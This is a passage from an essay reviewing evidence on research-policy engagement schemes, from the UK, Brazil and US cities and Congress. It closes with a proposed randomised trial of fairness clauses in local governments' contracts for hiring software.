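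Amsterdam's pilot served its purpose, because the city found the fault before using the model more widely. The city had followed much of researchers' advice on testing and correcting bias. The revised model would have passed a one-off audit before launch, but its single correction, based on past data, didn't hold up in about three months of use.

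## Tests of whether bridging efforts work

Organisations that bring researchers and policymakers together rarely test their work as carefully as Amsterdam tested its fraud model, which it tried on live applications before relying on it. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for every effort of this kind they could find in the UK, plus a selection abroad. They counted 1,923 activities at 513 organisations and found evaluations of only about 6% of these activities.

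They sorted the activities into nine practices. Some activities belong to more than one, so the entries add up to 2,321.

| Practice | Typical examples | Activities | Evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disseminating and communicating research | Policy briefs, newsletters | 503 | 26 |
| Formal requests for evidence | Consultations, advisory committees | 174 | 2 |
| Facilitating access to research | Rapid evidence reviews | 293 | 23 |
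| Building decision-makers' skills | Training in using evidence | 252 | 28 |
| Building researchers' skills | Secondments, internships | 253 | 9 |
| Building professional partnerships | Networks, joint projects | 286 | 28 |
| Strategic leadership | University policy teams | 257 | 4 |
| Rewarding impact | Prizes | 58 | 0 |
| Creating infrastructure and posts | Longer-term networks and jobs | 245 | 21 |

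The 6% is a rough figure, based on 141 of the 2,321 entries, and Oliver and colleagues put the range at 3% to 13%. Consultations and advisory committees are among the oldest ways for governments to get evidence, but there are almost no evaluations of them.

Many of the evaluations that do exist are end-of-project summaries by people who worked on the project. Participants usually said they valued the newsletter, the event or the contacts. Secondments tended to help the individual researcher more than the university that released them, and the host organisation gained an extra pair of hands for a while. Oliver and colleagues did not find one robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on society, or even on decision-makers' use of evidence. (They finished searching in December 2020, before journals published the experiments described below.)

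### Why evaluation is hard

If a state agency hosts a fairness researcher for a year and then rewrites its guidance on hiring software, the researcher may have caused the change, or the agency may have asked for a researcher because it already planned the rewrite. To tell which, an evaluator needs to compare the agency with similar ones that wanted a researcher and didn't get one. A scheme that places every researcher it can will not leave any such agencies for comparison.

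An evaluation can also end too soon. If the agency takes three years to finish the guidance and the evaluator has funding for two, the evaluator will have to report to the funder before the guidance is finished.

Oliver and colleagues put much of the blame on the schemes' goals. Organisers often say they want "research impact" or "policy change", which a newsletter can hardly achieve by itself. A newsletter might lead an official to ring one of its authors, and an evaluator could count those calls, but only if somebody had set them as the goal beforehand. The lack of proven effects therefore doesn't mean that the schemes failed.

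Oliver and colleagues suspect that some of this activity is harmful. Schemes compete for officials' attention, so a poor one can crowd out a better one. An official who finds a meeting with one academic useless may refuse to see the next. Competition may also favour researchers from rich universities, or those whose views officials already find acceptable. These harms are plausible given how the schemes work, but Oliver and colleagues did not measure them.

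### England's CAPE programme

A later evaluation, which shares two of its authors with that review, found some signs of them. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, followed a programme of five universities and several partners, including the Government Office for Science. CAPE paid for four kinds of activity:

- fellowships, which sent academics into policy organisations and brought officials to universities
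- seed funding for projects on a policy problem
- events where academics and officials could meet
- training for officials, and a support network for university staff

Between 2021 and 2024, the evaluators interviewed 129 people, observed 32 events and received 42 survey responses. Of the respondents, 29 reported changes in skills, 27 in relationships or trust, and 26 in how they understood an issue. Some visiting officials found their university meetings "mind-expanding", while another compared them to speed-dating. People were most consistently positive about the seed fund for projects that academics and officials had designed together.

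Seventeen people also said that the work had informed a decision or policy. In the interviews, however, participants talked about the influence they hoped to have and gave no specific examples of it. Mäkelä and colleagues found no evidence of an impact on policy processes or outcomes, but they did find symbolic use. The host of one event, for example, was glad to be able to "say that we have spoken to a range of experts".

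CAPE set out to discover which kinds of activity work best, but its organisers did not design it to compare them. They responded to opportunities as these came up, which often meant working with people they already knew. Of the survey respondents, 86% had done this sort of work before. Funding panels tended to favour proposals with links to other parts of CAPE. One official who hosted a fellow complained of repeating the same things in different forums, which is the duplication that Oliver and colleagues had worried about.

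All of this evidence comes from people who took part. Only 27% of those surveyed replied, and some participants may have been reluctant to criticise a programme that was funding them.

A similar programme for fairness research would probably produce the same gains in skills and contacts, since those gains depend little on the subject. It would probably also favour researchers who already advise governments. But better contacts would not settle which metric an agency should use. A seed fund might help more, because an enforcer could work with a researcher on a problem from an actual case, such as incomplete records.

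### Organisations that outlast a project

A government can also fund an organisation whose main job is to bring evidence to policymakers. Martin (2025), in *Leading research–policy engagement*, interviewed the leaders of 12 such organisations in Britain, which had between seven and about 100 staff each. Eight belonged to the What Works network, whose centres gather evidence on subjects such as policing, education and homelessness.

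Despite these differences, the leaders described similar experiences. Several started with a broad remit and narrowed it because working closely with policymakers takes so much time. They thought the unglamorous work of building relationships mattered most, but funders were often unwilling to pay for it. One team spent months assembling evidence that led directly to draft legislation, but a new secretary of state took over at the last minute.

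Some of these organisations have endowments lasting eight or fifteen years, others depend on grants of two or three years, and one has closed since the interviews. Martin, who interviewed the leaders, had led similar work, which helped them speak frankly but made Martin less of an outsider. The study relies on what the leaders said about themselves, and Martin calls for research into whether such organisations influence policy.

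Fairness research would be an awkward subject for a What Works centre, because the centre would have to choose a metric before it could rank anything, and people disagree about which metric to choose. Education is easier because few people object to ranking teaching methods by how much pupils learn. A fairness centre might do better with a narrow job, such as helping enforcers look for less discriminatory alternatives.

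### Research briefings for Brazilian mayors

The best evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. The larger one covered 1,818 municipalities and took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the results of earlier trials of such letters, and the mayors left with a short written brief.

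Of the mayors invited to the session, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group did. Hjort and colleagues estimated that a mayor's attendance raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

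They could not simply compare mayors who came with mayors who stayed away, because those who came may have been keener on collecting taxes in the first place. They compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never turned up. An invitation alone therefore raised the chance by only about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3). The estimate for attending is also imprecise:

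10.3 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or roughly −0.1 to 20.7 points

The true effect could be close to zero or twice the reported estimate. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the research from that of the advice, since no group of mayors was advised to send letters without also hearing the evidence for doing so.

Reminder letters were an easy case. They cost little, few people object to them, and they bring in money for the mayor's city. A rule requiring lenders to search for fairer models would put the cost on lenders, who would lobby against it. The applicants it helped might never know they had benefited. The mayors also received a template to copy, whereas few fairness papers contain anything an official could adopt as written. A city that buys hiring software for its own use is closer to the Brazilian case, because the same officials choose the policy and pay for it.

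The smaller experiment looked at how officials read research. First, 764 officials predicted the effect of a programme for young children, and then many of them were shown the result of a real study. On average, those who saw it moved their predictions towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly enough. One study was about 11 times the size of another, so by the researchers' calculation it should have had about 11 times the influence on an official's earlier opinion, but it had less than twice the influence.

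That weakness would matter a great deal in fairness work, because an official who paid too little attention to the number of applicants could accuse a small firm of discrimination over a disparity that arose by chance.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied whether 30 US cities acted on evidence from their own trials, which might seem harder to dismiss than evidence from another city. Between 2015 and 2019, a team of behavioural scientists helped city departments run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. From 2021, the researchers asked each department whether it had since used any of the tested versions. The departments had done so in 27% of cases.

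The trial results had surprisingly little effect on which changes departments adopted. Departments adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or a negative one. In a policy brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that the 118 experts they surveyed had expected departments to adopt 47% of the changes that clearly worked.

Whether the department had already been sending the letter mattered far more. Departments kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases where the trial only reworded an existing letter, but in only 6 of 52 where it created a new one. Someone already had the job of sending the existing letters, but no one had the job of sending the new ones, and most departments stopped once the trial ended. When the researchers asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful changes, the employees said a key factor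 was their leaders making it a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful.

The finding that evidence hardly affects adoption is uncertain, because with 73 trials, chance could easily hide a moderate effect. Departments adopted 38% of the changes in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, a gap that could be luck but may well be real. The researchers also didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, though the difference in adoption between those trials and the others remained in comparisons within the same city.

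This lesson probably carries over to fairness research better than the lesson from Brazil. New York's officials borrowed a federal ratio, and the federal credit examiners added a search for fairer models to their existing reviews. A researcher with a new idea may therefore do best to find a form, inspection or contract that it could fit into. But a poor metric could also get into a standard form and last as long as the four-fifths rule has.

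The comparison fails because the cases differ in cost and conflict. No company had a reason to sue over a clearer letter about parking fines, and the cities agreed on what they wanted the letters to achieve.

### Matching researchers with legislators

Legislators are harder to study than cities because they seldom have a policy ready to put into effect. Max Crowley, who studies ways to prevent social problems, and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a scheme that matches congressional offices with researchers, on the US Congress of 2019 to 2021. Its staff ask an office about its existing priorities, find researchers who work on them, and arrange meetings and follow-up, as one of the team describes in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024). An earlier pilot with ten offices had produced 79 requests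 for briefs, speakers and other help, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

The team randomly assigned offices to receive this help or not. Those that got it introduced 23% more bills on children and families that referred to research evidence, as measured by research-related terms in the text. In a rare measurement of conceptual use, these offices also came to place 7% more value on research as a way of understanding problems, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology.

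A bill can refer to evidence without following it, and most bills never become law. The scheme's developers ran the test themselves, so an independent trial would be useful.

Some of the same researchers tried a cheaper method on state legislators during the pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) assigned 3,034 legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over a year, each with a short research summary and an offer to answer questions. Another 1,016 received none. The emailed group wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. They used more technical terms but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. The researchers counted these posts by searching for set phrases, so they would presumably have included a post that said "data shows" before a false claim.

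Both methods could reach people who write laws on hiring software, and emails cost very little. The matching scheme would have a particular problem with fairness research, because it starts from what each office already cares about. Democrats and Republicans cite few of the same papers on race and inequality. If mostly Democratic offices asked for help with algorithmic discrimination, the scheme would send the research to people who already agreed with it. A count of research terms would then go up even if no office had changed its position.

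### A trial for fairness research

None of these experiments concerned algorithms. DellaVigna and colleagues list one about AI, which measured support for using AI in policy among 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan. Such a course could make ministers more supportive of AI without making them better at spotting a biased system.

A trial of fairness research would be feasible in local government because thousands of cities and counties hire people, and many of them buy software. Researchers could recruit local governments that expect to buy or renew hiring software within 18 months and assign them at random to two groups.

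Both groups would receive a model contract clause requiring the vendor to report how many people in each demographic group applied and how many got through, and to show that the software measures something the job requires. The clause would not set a metric or require anyone to adjust scores by race or sex, so it would avoid the most contested choices and the clearest legal risk. A researcher would also spend about five hours helping officials in one group fit the clause into their usual purchasing forms and answering their questions. The other group would get the same help after the trial.

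The comparison would test Oduro and colleagues' argument that research reaches policy through relationships more than through clear writing. If they are right, the group with a researcher should do much better than the group that only received the text.

The main outcome would be whether the signed contract contains both requirements. People who don't know which group a government belongs to could read the contracts, which are usually public records. This is a stricter test than asking officials whether they found the meetings useful. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence* (Long, Green and colleagues) describes a survey of congressional staff and a method for coding bills. The trial could adapt the survey as a secondary measure of conceptual use.

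Suppose 20% of the contracts in the comparison group would contain both requirements, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Each group then needs about this many contracts:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

If only half the governments sign a contract in time, the trial needs about 270 governments in each group. Helping 270 governments for five hours each would take 1,350 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Detecting a rise of only 10 points, about the effect of attending the session in Brazil, would require about 580 governments in each group, still fewer than Hjort and colleagues had.

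The researchers should also test whether officials understand what they asked for. They could show each official two invented vendor reports with the same impact ratio, one based on 300 applicants and one on 60,000, and ask which is stronger evidence of a real difference. They should record how many vendors bid, what they charge and how many hours officials spend, since a vendor may raise its price or decline to bid. They should draw lots separately among Democratic-led and Republican-led governments to see whether the help works in both.

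Fairer treatment of applicants would be the hardest thing to measure. Vendors would report results mainly to governments whose contracts required it, so the researchers could not use those reports to compare the two groups. But a local government should have its own records of who applied and who got an interview. If every government agreed at the start to share these records, the researchers could calculate selection rates for both groups, although many small employers would have too few applicants to analyse separately.
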